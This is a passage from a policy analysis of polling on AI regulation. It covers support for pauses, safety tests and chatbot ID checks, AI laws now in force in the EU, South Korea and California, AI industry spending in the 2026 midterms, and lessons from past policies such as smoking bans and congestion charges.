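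The choice of question matters more for a pause than for any other AI policy. Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* asked whether people supported a pause on AI that can outperform humans at most tasks "until stronger regulations are in place". AIPI asked about a ban on building anything more powerful than existing systems until research had shown it would be safe, and compared it with two different alternatives. The Quinnipiac University Poll offered four options for what AI companies should do.

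| Pollster | The choice | Chose to pause or stop |
|---|---|---|
| Verasight, July-August 2025 | Favour or oppose a temporary pause | 67% |
| AIPI, June 2026 | A ban or no regulation | 63% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Stop, slow down, or one of two other options | 30% |
| AIPI, June 2026 | A ban or safety requirements for advanced models | 21% |

In AIPI's survey, respondents preferred the ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%, but the same respondents, on the same day, preferred safety requirements to the ban by 66% to 21%. So about two in three Americans will accept a pause when the alternative is to do nothing, and between a fifth and a third prefer it when they can choose something milder. In the Quinnipiac survey, 47% chose slowing down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, from the same month, also reports that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. Campaigners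 tend to quote the support for a pause over doing nothing. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, reported that just under two-thirds of adults backed an immediate pause until developers had proved their systems safe.

Change Research polled 1,741 registered voters in February 2026 for *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, and they chose regulation even if it would hand China the lead, as opponents in Washington argue it would. In the December Fox News poll, eight in ten voters preferred careful development to rapid advances meant to keep ahead of countries like China. In the September Quinnipiac survey, 81% put safety above staying at the forefront of AI and 14% did the reverse, according to International Business Times' *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival* (2026). Slightly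 under half of adults say it is highly important for the government to compete with China on AI, as Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*.

Support for international rules is more vulnerable to this argument. The Program for Public Consultation found 77% in favour of an international treaty to regulate large-scale AI, apparently without giving people the arguments against it. AIPI asked about shared safety standards with other countries and included the objection that adversaries such as China would continue without restrictions. Overall, 55% supported the standards and 26% opposed them, while Republicans supported them by 49% to 33%. The two proposals differ, so the objection can't account for the whole 22-point gap, but this was the weakest result for any rule on AI developers that AIPI tested with arguments on both sides.

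Higher prices probably reduce support for AI rules more than any of this, although the evidence concerns data centres, the buildings that house the computers AI runs on. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* reports a Politico poll in which 37% would support a new data centre in their area and 28% would oppose it. Support fell to 23% if it added $5 a month to their energy bill, and to 12% if it added $50. People might pay more willingly for a safety rule than for a local data centre, but the $5 increase removed more than a third of the support, a far larger effect than a warning about slower innovation seems to have.

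Identity checks for chatbots would also place demands on users, and the best evidence of how people would react comes from Britain. In the Ipsos survey of June 2026, support for a ban on under-16s using social media fell from 69% to 50% if everyone would have to upload an ID or credit card. Support for age checks on pornography sites did not fall when YouGov spelled out that all visitors would face them, probably because many people never expected to visit. Chatbots are closer to social media because many people use them. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 1,330 American adults, only 16% said they had not used or interacted with AI in the past month. An ID check for chatbots would therefore probably start with the support of about half the public, well below the four-fifths that want a regulator. Limits on how much adults may use AI themselves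 would presumably get less support, but pollsters seem not to have asked about them.

### Strength of feeling and votes

Support for AI rules in general is both broad and strong. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 74% of Americans said it was very important for the country to establish guardrails for AI, and another 17% said it was somewhat important. Fewer people felt strongly about a specific measure. In the Verasight survey, 67% favoured a pause, and just over half of that group favoured it strongly.

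Many supporters of AI rules also see merit in the arguments against them. The Program for Public Consultation's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a survey that gave people briefings and arguments, checked by experts from both sides, before asking for a decision. Between 59% and 69% found the arguments against testing and auditing AI programs convincing, including the argument that this much caution would hurt innovation. Between 77% and 84% found the arguments in favour convincing, and 79% finally supported a government test.

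That is reassuring for supporters of the test, since people had heard a fair version of the case against it, but they heard it only once. In Massachusetts in 1986, a radio host attacked the seat-belt law daily, and the law got 15 points less in the referendum than it had in the summer poll. A drop that large would still leave the government test, which had 78% support in 2026, with a clear majority, but it would reduce AIPI's 65% for a compulsory safety review to 50%.

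Opinion on AI also doesn't translate clearly into support for one party. In late September 2026, 23% of adults trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more and 39% trusted neither, according to AP-NORC. Ortutay and Sanders report that 67% disapproved of how President Trump was handling the issue. Voters who wanted tighter rules had a reason to be unhappy with the president, but many had no obvious alternative.

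The Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins that November. *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), by the law firm WilmerHale, says candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, electricity bills blamed on data centres, and children's use of chatbots. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), by the newsletter Transformer, says AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures, but the AI industry's campaign groups did poorly and groups that favour safety rules did well. Transformer thinks strong AI legislation has become much more likely, although it would still need Trump's signature.

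Candidates mostly chose themes that people could connect to their own job, bills or children. Safety tests for advanced models poll at around 70% but were not prominent. When a large majority supports a policy but rarely votes on the issue, legislators can act with public support but lose few votes by doing nothing. That majority may also do little to defend a law against a smaller group that cares more.

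### AI laws already in force

The European Union's AI Act became law in 2024 and takes effect in stages. South Korea's AI Basic Act and California's SB 53 and SB 243 took effect in January 2026. SB 53 covers developers of the most advanced AI models, and SB 243 covers companion chatbots, which people use for company or emotional support.

| Rule | When it takes effect | What a member of the public would notice |
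|---|---|---|
| EU bans on practices such as social scoring and emotion recognition at work | 2 February 2025 | Very little, because few people had met these practices |
| EU duties for general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots | 2 August 2025, with fines possible a year later | Almost nothing beyond a published summary of the training data |
| EU duties for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit | 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, after a postponement | Nothing yet |
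| South Korea's AI Basic Act | 22 January 2026, with at least a year's grace before fines | Notices that a service uses AI, and labels on AI-generated content |
| California's SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | Safety documents on developers' websites |
| California's SB 243 | 1 January 2026 | Companion chatbots that disclose they are AI, and regular reminders for minors |

The EU added a ban on AI "nudification" apps, which make fake nude images of real people, and the ban began to apply on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). This ban could matter to ordinary people, particularly teenagers and their parents, but it is too recent for any follow-up survey.

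The EU postponed the stage of its AI rules that people would feel most. The high-risk duties cover systems that sort job applicants, score borrowers or grade students, and most of them were due to start on 2 August 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the amendment delaying them took effect on 27 July. The duties now start in December 2027, or in August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. Pollsters therefore still have a year to ask Europeans about these duties before they apply.

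SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, report serious safety incidents to the state, and protect employees who raise concerns. A Californian could use a chatbot every day without learning that the law exists. South Korea's law is more visible because users see its notices, but the notices don't stop them from doing anything.

The United States has no comparable federal law. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order asking AI developers to submit their models to the government for a voluntary security review, according to the Miami Herald. About a week later, AIPI asked voters whether they preferred a voluntary or a required review, and 65% chose required and 22% voluntary. Voluntary review had hardly any time to become the status quo. The question also didn't mention that it was already government policy, so the poll can't show whether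 people would have viewed it more favorably had they known. An experiment like that of Granulo and colleagues could test this by telling half the respondents that the review had already begun.

### Surveys before and after

None of these laws has before-and-after evidence like that for Ireland's smoking ban or Stockholm's congestion charge. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, ran a comparative survey in April 2025, two months after the EU's bans took effect and four months before the duties for general-purpose models. It reported that citizens did not want AI regulation weakened. That fits the American results, but one survey can't show whether the bans had changed anyone's mind. There seems to be no survey for South Korea or California that asked the same question before and after January 2026.

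National polls include too few Californians to fill the gap in the state's data. California has about 12% of the US population, so the Annenberg Public Policy Center's sample of 1,330 would include roughly 150 Californians. After allowing for the survey's weighting, the margin of error for that group would be about ten points either way, so the poll could detect only a change as big as Stockholm's.

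The closest thing to a baseline is a set of questions the Program for Public Consultation has asked since March 2024, all about proposals that Congress has not enacted. The 2026 column comes from the program's later series.

| Proposal | March 2024 | July-August 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government test for AI programs that make important decisions | 81% | 79% | 78% |
| Government audits of such programs already in use | 77% | 78% | 74% |
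| No deepfakes in political campaign advertising | 84% | 80% | 82% |
| Labels on deepfakes that people share publicly | 83% | 80% | 86% |
| Treaty banning weapons that fire without a human command | 81% | 74% | 79% |

Each survey has a margin of error of about three points, and the questions were not identical. The 2025 version of the weapons question also mentioned an international agency to enforce the ban, and the 2026 surveys seem to have dropped the briefings. Allowing for these differences, support hardly changed in two years. If Congress passed one of these measures, a ten-point change a year later would be easy to see, provided the pollster kept the same wording.

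If support rose after an AI law took effect, it would be hard to tell whether the law caused the rise, because support can also grow without one. In *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) asked elected local officials the same questions in 2022 and 2023, with samples of just over 500 each time. The share who thought AI should be regulated rose from 56% to 74%, with increases from 43% to 68% among Republicans and from 75% to 84% among Democrats. OpenAI had released ChatGPT between the two surveys, and no comprehensive federal AI law had come into force.

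These were officials, who may follow policy more closely than the public, and the researchers can't rule out other causes. Still, if Congress had passed an AI law at the end of 2022, a before-and-after survey would have recorded an 18-point rise, and people would have attributed it to the law. AI has changed so fast since then that a comparison group matters even more than it did for tolls or smoking bans, and US states without an AI law could provide one. AIPI found that 50% of voters would let states regulate AI until Congress passes a law and another 20% would let them regardless, so states will probably keep adopting different rules at different times.

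### Too much or too little regulation

Pollsters ask more often whether there is enough AI regulation than whether people support a particular law. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's survey, which ran from 17 February to 20 March 2026, 65% of adults said the government had done too little to regulate AI, 26% said about the right amount and 8% said too much. Subtracting the "too much" share from the "too little" share gives a relative preference of 57 points for more regulation.

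| Group | Too little | About right | Too much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 77% | 14% | 9% |
| Independents | 72% | 18% | 10% |
| Republicans | 53% | 39% | 7% |

The party gap here is much wider than on the Program for Public Consultation's proposals, which Republicans backed almost as often as Democrats. Party loyalty may explain the difference, because people were judging what the government had done under a Republican. Few Republicans thought there was too much regulation, but they were more likely than Democrats to be content with the existing amount.

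The rise from an earlier 58% to 65% isn't a trend in demand for regulation, because the 58% comes from a question with no option for "about right". RealClearPolling's *To AI or Not To AI?* cites the figure from a 2024 Pew Research Center survey, in which 58% chose "not gone far enough" on regulating AI and 21% chose "gone too far" when asked which of the two worried them more.

Because these questions measure relative preference, the thermostatic model predicts that the 65% will fall if Congress passes a strong AI law, perhaps well before the law takes effect. Opponents could then claim that the public had turned against the law, although the fall need not mean that anyone had. The fall isn't certain, because in England demand for more limits on smoking kept growing as the rules got tighter.

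## Where the comparison with AI rules holds and where it fails

Support grew most for laws that changed what ordinary people did every day, such as Ireland's smoking ban and Stockholm's congestion charge. Many proposed AI rules would change only what a few companies do, and most people would never notice them. How well the older cases apply to an AI rule therefore depends largely on whether the rule would affect people's daily lives.

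### Rules that users meet and rules that bind developers

Some rules directly affect people whenever they use AI. A chatbot may have to check their age, label the images it makes or refuse certain requests. Other rules bind the companies that build AI systems. A company may have to test a model before releasing it, report accidents to a regulator or stay under a limit on the computing power used in training.

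Research on American welfare reform suggests that this difference matters a lot. In August 1996 President Clinton signed a law that put time limits and work requirements on cash benefits for poor families. Some of his advisers expected the public to become more generous because taxpayers would start to see the poor as workers. Soss and Schram tested that prediction in *Welfare reform as a failed political strategy* by comparing answers given before 1992 with answers given after 1997 in two long-running national surveys. They left out the years between, when the campaign for reform had a sharp but short-lived effect on opinion.

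The prediction failed. Americans were about as likely as before to blame poverty on lack of effort, and opposition to raising poor people's living standards increased. In 2001, half the public answered "no" or "don't know" when asked whether welfare had changed significantly in the past five years. The law did make welfare less of a public concern, and the share of people who named it as one of the country's most important problems fell from 26.6% in 1996 to 4.8% in 2000.

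Soss and Schram explain the result by separating how visible a policy is from how close it is to people's lives. Welfare was very visible because politicians and newspapers talked about it constantly. But it was distant from most Americans, since the old programme never enrolled more than 6% of the population. People who can't check a policy against their own experience rely on what politicians and the media tell them, and on what they already believe.

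Americans did view welfare recipients more favourably in 2001 than in 1994, but 1994 fell in the middle of the reform campaign, so the finding depends on the choice of baseline. More importantly for AI, Soss and Schram mostly measured beliefs about the poor and willingness to help them, not support for the law. Majorities wanted reform before 1996 and liked it afterwards, and 61% of those who knew about it in 2001 said it was working well. The study is therefore good evidence that a distant law seldom changes wider beliefs, but weaker evidence on whether support for the law itself can grow.

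Campbell, who reviewed research on policy feedback in the United States and Europe, adds that people must be able to trace a benefit to the policy that produced it. Together, these ideas give a rough forecast for AI rules.

| Rule | How people meet it | Likely change in support once in force |
|---|---|---|
| ID checks for chatbots, limits on what adults may use AI for | Directly, knowing that a law requires it | Large: a low point around the start, then a rise if the rule works smoothly or a further fall if it doesn't |
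| Labels on AI content, refusals by chatbots | Directly, but often without knowing whether a law is responsible | Small |
| A pause on more powerful models, a compute limit | Through the news | Depends on what politicians and journalists tell people |
| Safety tests, accident reports | Hardly at all | Very small, unless an accident puts the rule in the news |

Nobody has tested this forecast on AI rules, but it fits several of the older cases. In the speed-limit experiment, opinion changed almost only among frequent drivers. Australian parents hardly changed their minds about an account ban that did not remove most children's accounts. How directly a rule affects people predicts how much their opinion will change, but not in which direction. Year-round daylight saving time affected every household in 1974, and support for it fell sharply.

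Refusals are the hardest case to fit into this comparison, because a user whose chatbot declines a request can't easily tell whether the cause is a law, the company's own policy or a technical fault. If users blame the company, they won't turn against the law over the refusal, but they won't get used to the law either. Canada's carbon charge had the opposite problem, because drivers could trace the cost to the government at the petrol pump while few noticed the rebate.

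A rule on companies can still directly affect people who live next to what it restricts. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026), a guide from an advocacy body, the Higher Ground Institute, reports that voters opposed data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures in November 2026. If a town votes to keep a data centre out, residents will be able to see a year later that it isn't there, but nobody will be able to see a model that a safety test kept off the market.

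### Why support might grow anyway

Status quo bias can raise support for a policy even when people notice no benefit. In Stockholm, support more than tripled among people who thought the congestion charge did not reduce traffic queues. By that reasoning, an AI testing law could gain support even though people can't see the accidents it prevents.

People can only get used to a rule if they know it exists. Half of Americans were still unaware of the welfare reform five years later, and few Californians have probably heard of SB 53, the state's law on advanced models. The loss-aversion arithmetic has a similar weakness, because it doubles the benefit people believe they get, which has no effect if they believe they get none. On the other hand, a testing law places no direct burden on most people, so they have little reason to want it repealed, and support should stay roughly where it started.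 The argument that support grows is much stronger for an ID check, which users would encounter and could get used to.

The problems people fear also tend not to appear. Stockholm did not get the jams on its ring roads that residents expected, and fewer Australian children reported harm from the account ban than had predicted it. An ID check for chatbots could also be less trouble than people expect, if it takes a minute and users then forget about it. But the British public's main worry about age checks is a leak of personal data, which can happen years after the checks begin, whereas motorists find out how a toll affects them in the first week.

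Opponents of rules on AI developers fear that the rules will slow AI progress or let China pull ahead. No one can observe how fast AI would have progressed without the rules, so experience can't settle the dispute, and both sides can keep arguing for as long as the rules exist.

### Why AI rules may not follow the usual path

Harms that a rule prevents are hard to see. Researchers could estimate that New York's seat belt law saved 220 lives in a year by comparing road deaths with earlier figures, but no such record exists for rare AI disasters. If a test keeps a dangerous model from the public, most people will notice only a delayed product, while a model that passes the test and then does serious damage will be widely reported.

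Regulators could publish what their tests catch. Reynolds, Stautz and colleagues (2020), in *Communicating the effectiveness and ineffectiveness of government policies*, pooled experiments in which some people read evidence about whether a policy worked and others read none. Evidence of success raised support by the equivalent of a move from 50% to 54%, and evidence of failure lowered it by the equivalent of a move from 50% to 44%. The estimate for failure comes from about 5,000 participants, compared with nearly 31,000 for success, and the margins of error overlap, so evidence of failure may not have a larger effect. Publishing results is probably worth doing, but a four-point gain is small next to the 19-point rise in Stockholm during its trial.

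A toll of €2 stays at €2 until somebody raises it, but the burden of an AI rule may also grow, because people give up more under a rule that withholds a capability as that capability becomes more useful. Take the resident from the earlier example, who values a rule's benefit at 15 a day and feels losses twice as strongly as gains. Once the resident is used to the rule, losing its benefit would feel like losing 30, so the resident wants to keep the rule as long as it takes away less than 30 a day. Suppose the rule withholds an AI tool that would be worth 10 a day to the resident in the first year, 20 in the second and 40 in the third. The resident turns against the same rule in the third year because the tool would then be worth more than 30 a day.

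That calculation holds the rule's benefit fixed, but a more capable system may also be more dangerous. If the resident's estimate of the danger doubled each year too, the benefit would feel like 120 by the third year, and support would hold. So support for such a rule depends on whether the public's sense of danger grows as fast as the usefulness of what the rule withholds. People also tend not to miss a product they have never tried, though they might if they saw people in other countries using it.

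AI rules will also need frequent revision. *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* (Irwin, Hashim and Ford, 2026) reports an estimate by METR, which evaluates AI systems, that the pace of improvement at Anthropic has doubled in the past year. A rule written for one generation of models may soon be too strict or too weak for the next. Support for congestion charges fell in both Stockholm and Gothenburg after the cities raised them, and Börjesson advised avoiding planned increases because each one reopens the debate. AI legislators can't easily avoid reopening the debate, because they will have to keep updating their rules.

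England's experience with tobacco is more encouraging. The government added one measure after another, and the share of people who wanted more rose. The difference may be that the Swedish revisions raised the price for people who were already paying. If so, a regulator could tighten a testing standard for developers many times without the public noticing, while each new demand on chatbot users would risk another dip in support. LawAI, a research organisation that works on AI law, proposes "radical optionality", in which governments avoid overregulating in the short term but quickly build the institutions, sources of information and legal powers they might need later. Fewer rules would then need revising, but people would also wait longer to live under any.

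Some AI duties may change before they take effect. The EU has already postponed its rules for high-risk uses such as hiring. Lawmakers can also weaken a rule, as they did with the EU's requirement that new cars carry technology to stop speeding. Van Wee and colleagues report that public and political support was low for the strict version, which controls the car's speed. The final legislation of 2022 therefore let manufacturers choose weaker options such as warning sounds, so drivers never had the chance to get used to the strict version.

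Delay gives pollsters time to collect a proper baseline. It might even increase support if people treated the law as settled and began to rationalise it early. But once legislators have postponed a duty, it looks as if they might do so again. In the experiment on phone use while driving, even a small chance that the ban would fail increased resistance.

Finally, support for most AI rules is already high, so it has little room to grow, and any temporary enthusiasm at the start will wear off. For these rules, a good result would be steady support. Support could still become firmer, as it did for New York's seat belt law. Total support rose only six points in the law's first nine months, but the share "very much" in favour rose eight. Firmness may matter more than the total in a referendum or a repeal fight, since the Massachusetts seat belt law had 61% support in a poll and still lost its referendum.

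### Companies, money and parties

*Backlash Politics in America's Disunited and Polarized State* (2022), by the political scientist Eric Patashnik, uses the term "policy backlash" for any change in policy, or attempt at one, that "produces widely noticed resistance". His examples include the seat-belt interlock and resistance to the Affordable Care Act and to Covid restrictions. Backlash usually needs pressure from both the public and political leaders, and it needs people with a motive and the means to act. A policy gives people a motive when, for instance, it concentrates its burdens on a few or threatens arrangements that people depend on.

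To see whether backlash has become more common, Patashnik coded 1,932 *New York Times* articles from 1960 to 2019 that used the word "backlash" about domestic policy. The five years with the most such articles were 1964, 1966, 2016, 2017 and 2019. In the 1960s the articles mostly concerned civil rights, but later they also covered health care, trade and immigration. The count is a rough measure, because journalists may just have grown fonder of the word. Patashnik notes that backlash often fails to reverse a policy. But people who lose a policy fight now have more reason to keep going, because they may win the next one.

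AI developers have a motive and the means to oppose regulation. A testing law would put its costs on a handful of rich companies and spread its benefits over everyone, so the companies would notice it even if the public didn't. An ID check for chatbots would annoy millions of users, who are harder to organise without someone like the Boston radio host Jerry Williams.

Companies and their investors have already campaigned on a large scale. Most of the money went through super PACs, American campaign groups that may spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. The Leading the Future network launched in August 2025 with about $100 million (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Its main donors include the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It wants light regulation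 and a single national rulebook overriding state laws. A rival network, Public First, has significant backing from Anthropic and wants stronger safeguards.

National rules that override state ones are a particular threat to growth in public support. If Congress cancelled the state laws now in force, nobody would live under them long enough for opinion to change. Stan (2026), in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*, writes that the industry-backed groups aim to block state AI rules and punish the lawmakers who push them.

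They did poorly in the November 2026 midterms. The network spent $4.8 million on a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, the most it spent on any competitive general-election race, and she lost to a Democrat who had called her "Data Center Darline". In an earlier congressional primary, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman who co-wrote a state AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost, but the winner had also campaigned on AI safety.

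A few days before the vote, Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, found from federal election records that only 5% of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Leading the Future and Public First had put $50.7 million into the primaries, mostly into competitive races. Leading the Future then spent modestly on the general election, mostly in safe seats. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, explains that the cryptocurrency industry also spends on likely winners because this rewards friendly politicians and produces an impressive success rate. The main crypto network won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite and 10 of the 18 competitive ones. White argues that the groups' power in Congress comes largely from lawmakers' fear of them, and that the results have weakened this fear.

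One election is weak evidence that industry money can't defeat AI rules. Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats, and Gage warns that it is hard to separate the effect of the money from the effect of that wave. By Gage's figures, the industry's allies also spent less ($27.9 million) than groups that favour safety rules or oppose the industry ($44.4 million). Leading the Future still has more than $20 million, and companies can lobby and sue after a law passes, when voters are paying less attention.

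Companies can also buy what looks like public opposition. The newsletter Transformer reported that a group called Build American AI was advertising a list of more than 500,000 supporters after spending at least half a million dollars on ads to recruit them, or about a dollar a name. In Massachusetts in 1986, about 31,000 valid signatures were enough to put the seat belt law to a vote. But the better-funded side lost that referendum, which suggests that money matters less than whether opponents have an argument people already half believe.

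Party conflict may be a bigger danger than money. It kept Canada's carbon charge in dispute for six years, whereas Stockholm's charge became safe when the parties that had opposed it took it over. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, asked how this might develop for AI. They surveyed American state legislators in late 2021 and early 2022 and studied legislative debates in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois over AI laws passed between 2019 and 2022. They identify four things that can set off party conflict over a new issue:

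- how people define the problem, for example as bias or as competition with China
- which tools they propose, since a binding rule divides the parties more than a study group does
- who speaks for a proposal, with academics less divisive than technology executives or civil rights groups
- which existing policy area the issue lands in, since some, such as criminal justice, are already partisan

Early AI bills often passed with votes from both parties because neither party had claimed the issue yet. Supporters could attach a bill to a quiet policy area, a tactic that Jacobson and colleagues call "subsystem shopping". They argue that this has become harder as lobbying has become more coordinated and proposals have moved from general principles to stricter policy tools.

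Their survey can't show the partisan gap narrowing, because it took place before ChatGPT existed and only 129 of the 7,355 legislators they contacted took part. But Republican and Democratic voters favour most AI proposals at similar rates, and the gap between local officials of the two parties halved between 2022 and 2023. *What Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon Have in Common* (Janssen, 2026) describes left-wing and right-wing critics of AI joining forces.

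The midterms may change that. Gage reports that the Democrats Public First backed won while most of the Republicans it backed lost, so Congress will have fewer Republicans who are indebted to the safety movement. If Democrats pass an AI law that voters see as theirs, Republicans will have a reason to run against it. But until 2029 any federal law needs President Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both houses, so Republicans would find it awkward to disown. If one party passes a state law alone, the other party can disown it more easily.

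### Unregulated AI becomes normal too

Status quo bias works against a rule until it takes effect, and then in its favor. Most American adults already use AI. Each year without limits makes unlimited use more normal, so a later limit will feel like losing something people already have.

Suppose a chatbot feature is worth 10 a day to someone, a rule against it would prevent harm that the person values at 12, and losses feel twice as large as equal gains. If the feature is not yet available, allowing it means a gain of 10 and a harm that feels like 24, so the person prefers to keep it off the market. If the feature has been available for two years, banning it means a loss that feels like 20 and a gain of 12, so the person wants to keep it. The only difference between the two cases is whether the rule or the feature came first.

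There is some weak evidence of this in Australia, where parents of young children supported the social media age limit more than parents of older children, many of whom already had accounts. But the surveys differ in too many ways to prove the point, and parents of teenagers may know more about how easy the ban is to get round.

A rule can win support even when it restricts an established habit. People had smoked in pubs for generations before the bans, and had always been able to drive into central Stockholm for free. Opposition was strong beforehand in both cases, but support grew anyway. People may also turn against AI as they get used to it. Brookings' *The coming AI backlash will shape future regulation* (2025) argues that with cars, television and the internet, the public called for government action as problems accumulated. It gives no figures, but its argument fits the growing demand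 for limits on smoking in England.

Waiting therefore has two opposite effects, which probably apply to different rules. Known harms build support for rules on companies, which take nothing away from users. Rules that would remove a popular feature, or put an ID check in front of it, become harder to introduce the longer people have used the feature freely. A legislature that expects to want such a limit has a reason to apply it to new products first. LawAI's approach of building legal powers now and using them later doesn't avoid this problem, because people get used to what AI lets them do while those powers go unused.

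### Timing and design

Advice on how to bring in a contested measure is plentiful, and some of it has much better evidence behind it than the rest.

The best-supported advice is not to treat a poll taken in the last months before a policy takes effect as a forecast. Support rose after the policy took effect in all the published studies of road pricing, and people in controlled experiments were less angry about policies already in force. Van Wee and colleagues say policymakers can expect growing support, but they admit that nearly all the academic evidence comes from road pricing. The advice applies to AI rules whose effects users would notice and that most people oppose or only narrowly favour. It does not apply to a testing law with 70% support, and it would have been wrong for year-round daylight saving time.

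Politicians also try to leave as much time as possible between the start of a measure and the next election. This makes sense because more time lets people adjust, but the referendums on record support it less than one might expect. Stockholm's voters kept their charge after a seven-month trial, while Gothenburg's voted against theirs after twenty months. Massachusetts repealed one belt law and kept another, each less than a year after it took effect. A longer gap also gives opponents time to organise and governments time to raise the price.

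Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, expects Congress to pass a law in the first few months of 2027 that requires testing and approval of the most powerful models. If it took effect at the start of 2028, Americans would have lived under it for ten months by the next presidential election, as long as Massachusetts had lived under its first seat belt law. But hardly anyone would notice the effects of a testing law, even after ten years. Irwin and colleagues think voters in 2028 will judge politicians by whether AI policy has changed their daily lives. If they are right, politicians would probably get little credit for a testing law, even though it is the kind most likely to pass.

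A trial followed by a vote worked in Stockholm, and Börjesson recommends it, but trials can also go wrong. In the laboratory traffic game, a useful toll looked useless in the first few rounds, so a trial needs to last beyond the initial confusion. People also have less reason to accept a temporary rule as settled. Still, a trial can help lawmakers fix a rule. Congress treated year-round daylight time as an experiment, paid for a study and then ended it only for the dark winter months. Age checks, labels and limits on companion chatbots would suit a trial, because problems would show up within months. Voters would learn nothing from a trial of a rule against rare disasters, since they would expect a year without a disaster with or without the rule.

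Evidence is mixed on whether governments should provide a visible benefit early, as many people advise. Readers who learned about a car ban's benefits were less angry about it, and research on policy feedback finds that large, traceable benefits shape opinion. But telling Canadians exactly how much carbon rebate they received did not raise support, and may have lowered it. For AI, legislators could combine a testing law with something people would notice, such as quick removal of fake nude images or a right to have a person review a rejected loan application. Nobody has tested whether that would protect the testing requirements. Welfare reform gives some reason for doubt, because its popularity did not extend to other help for the poor.

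The other half of that advice is to hide the costs. Patashnik, in *Limiting Policy Backlash*, lists low-visibility taxes among the strategies for avoiding a backlash, and says such strategies can "load the dice" in favour of lasting change without neutralising the opposition. But a hidden cost can become a scandal when opponents find it, and Ontario's government tried to create one with its stickers on petrol pumps. Hiding costs also leaves the public unable to judge whether a rule is worth having. In the traffic game, players turned against a toll that hurt them because they could see what it cost.

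Van Wee and colleagues recommend a champion, a prominent person who argues for the measure, and give the example of Ralph Nader, who campaigned for American seat belt laws. Their advice is based on measures that succeeded, and nobody has counted how many failed measures also had champions. A champion from one party might also weaken support for AI rules, which currently comes from both parties.

AI changes fast enough that some form of review seems necessary, but review clauses, which require a legislature or regulator to look at a law again after a set time, have almost no direct evidence behind them. The indirect evidence comes from the speed-limit and phone-ban experiments, in which certainty made people more accepting. That suggests keeping the law permanent and reviewing only its details, such as which models need testing and how. If the whole law expired unless legislators renewed it,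 opponents would have a reason to keep campaigning until the renewal date, and everyone else would have less reason to get used to the rule.
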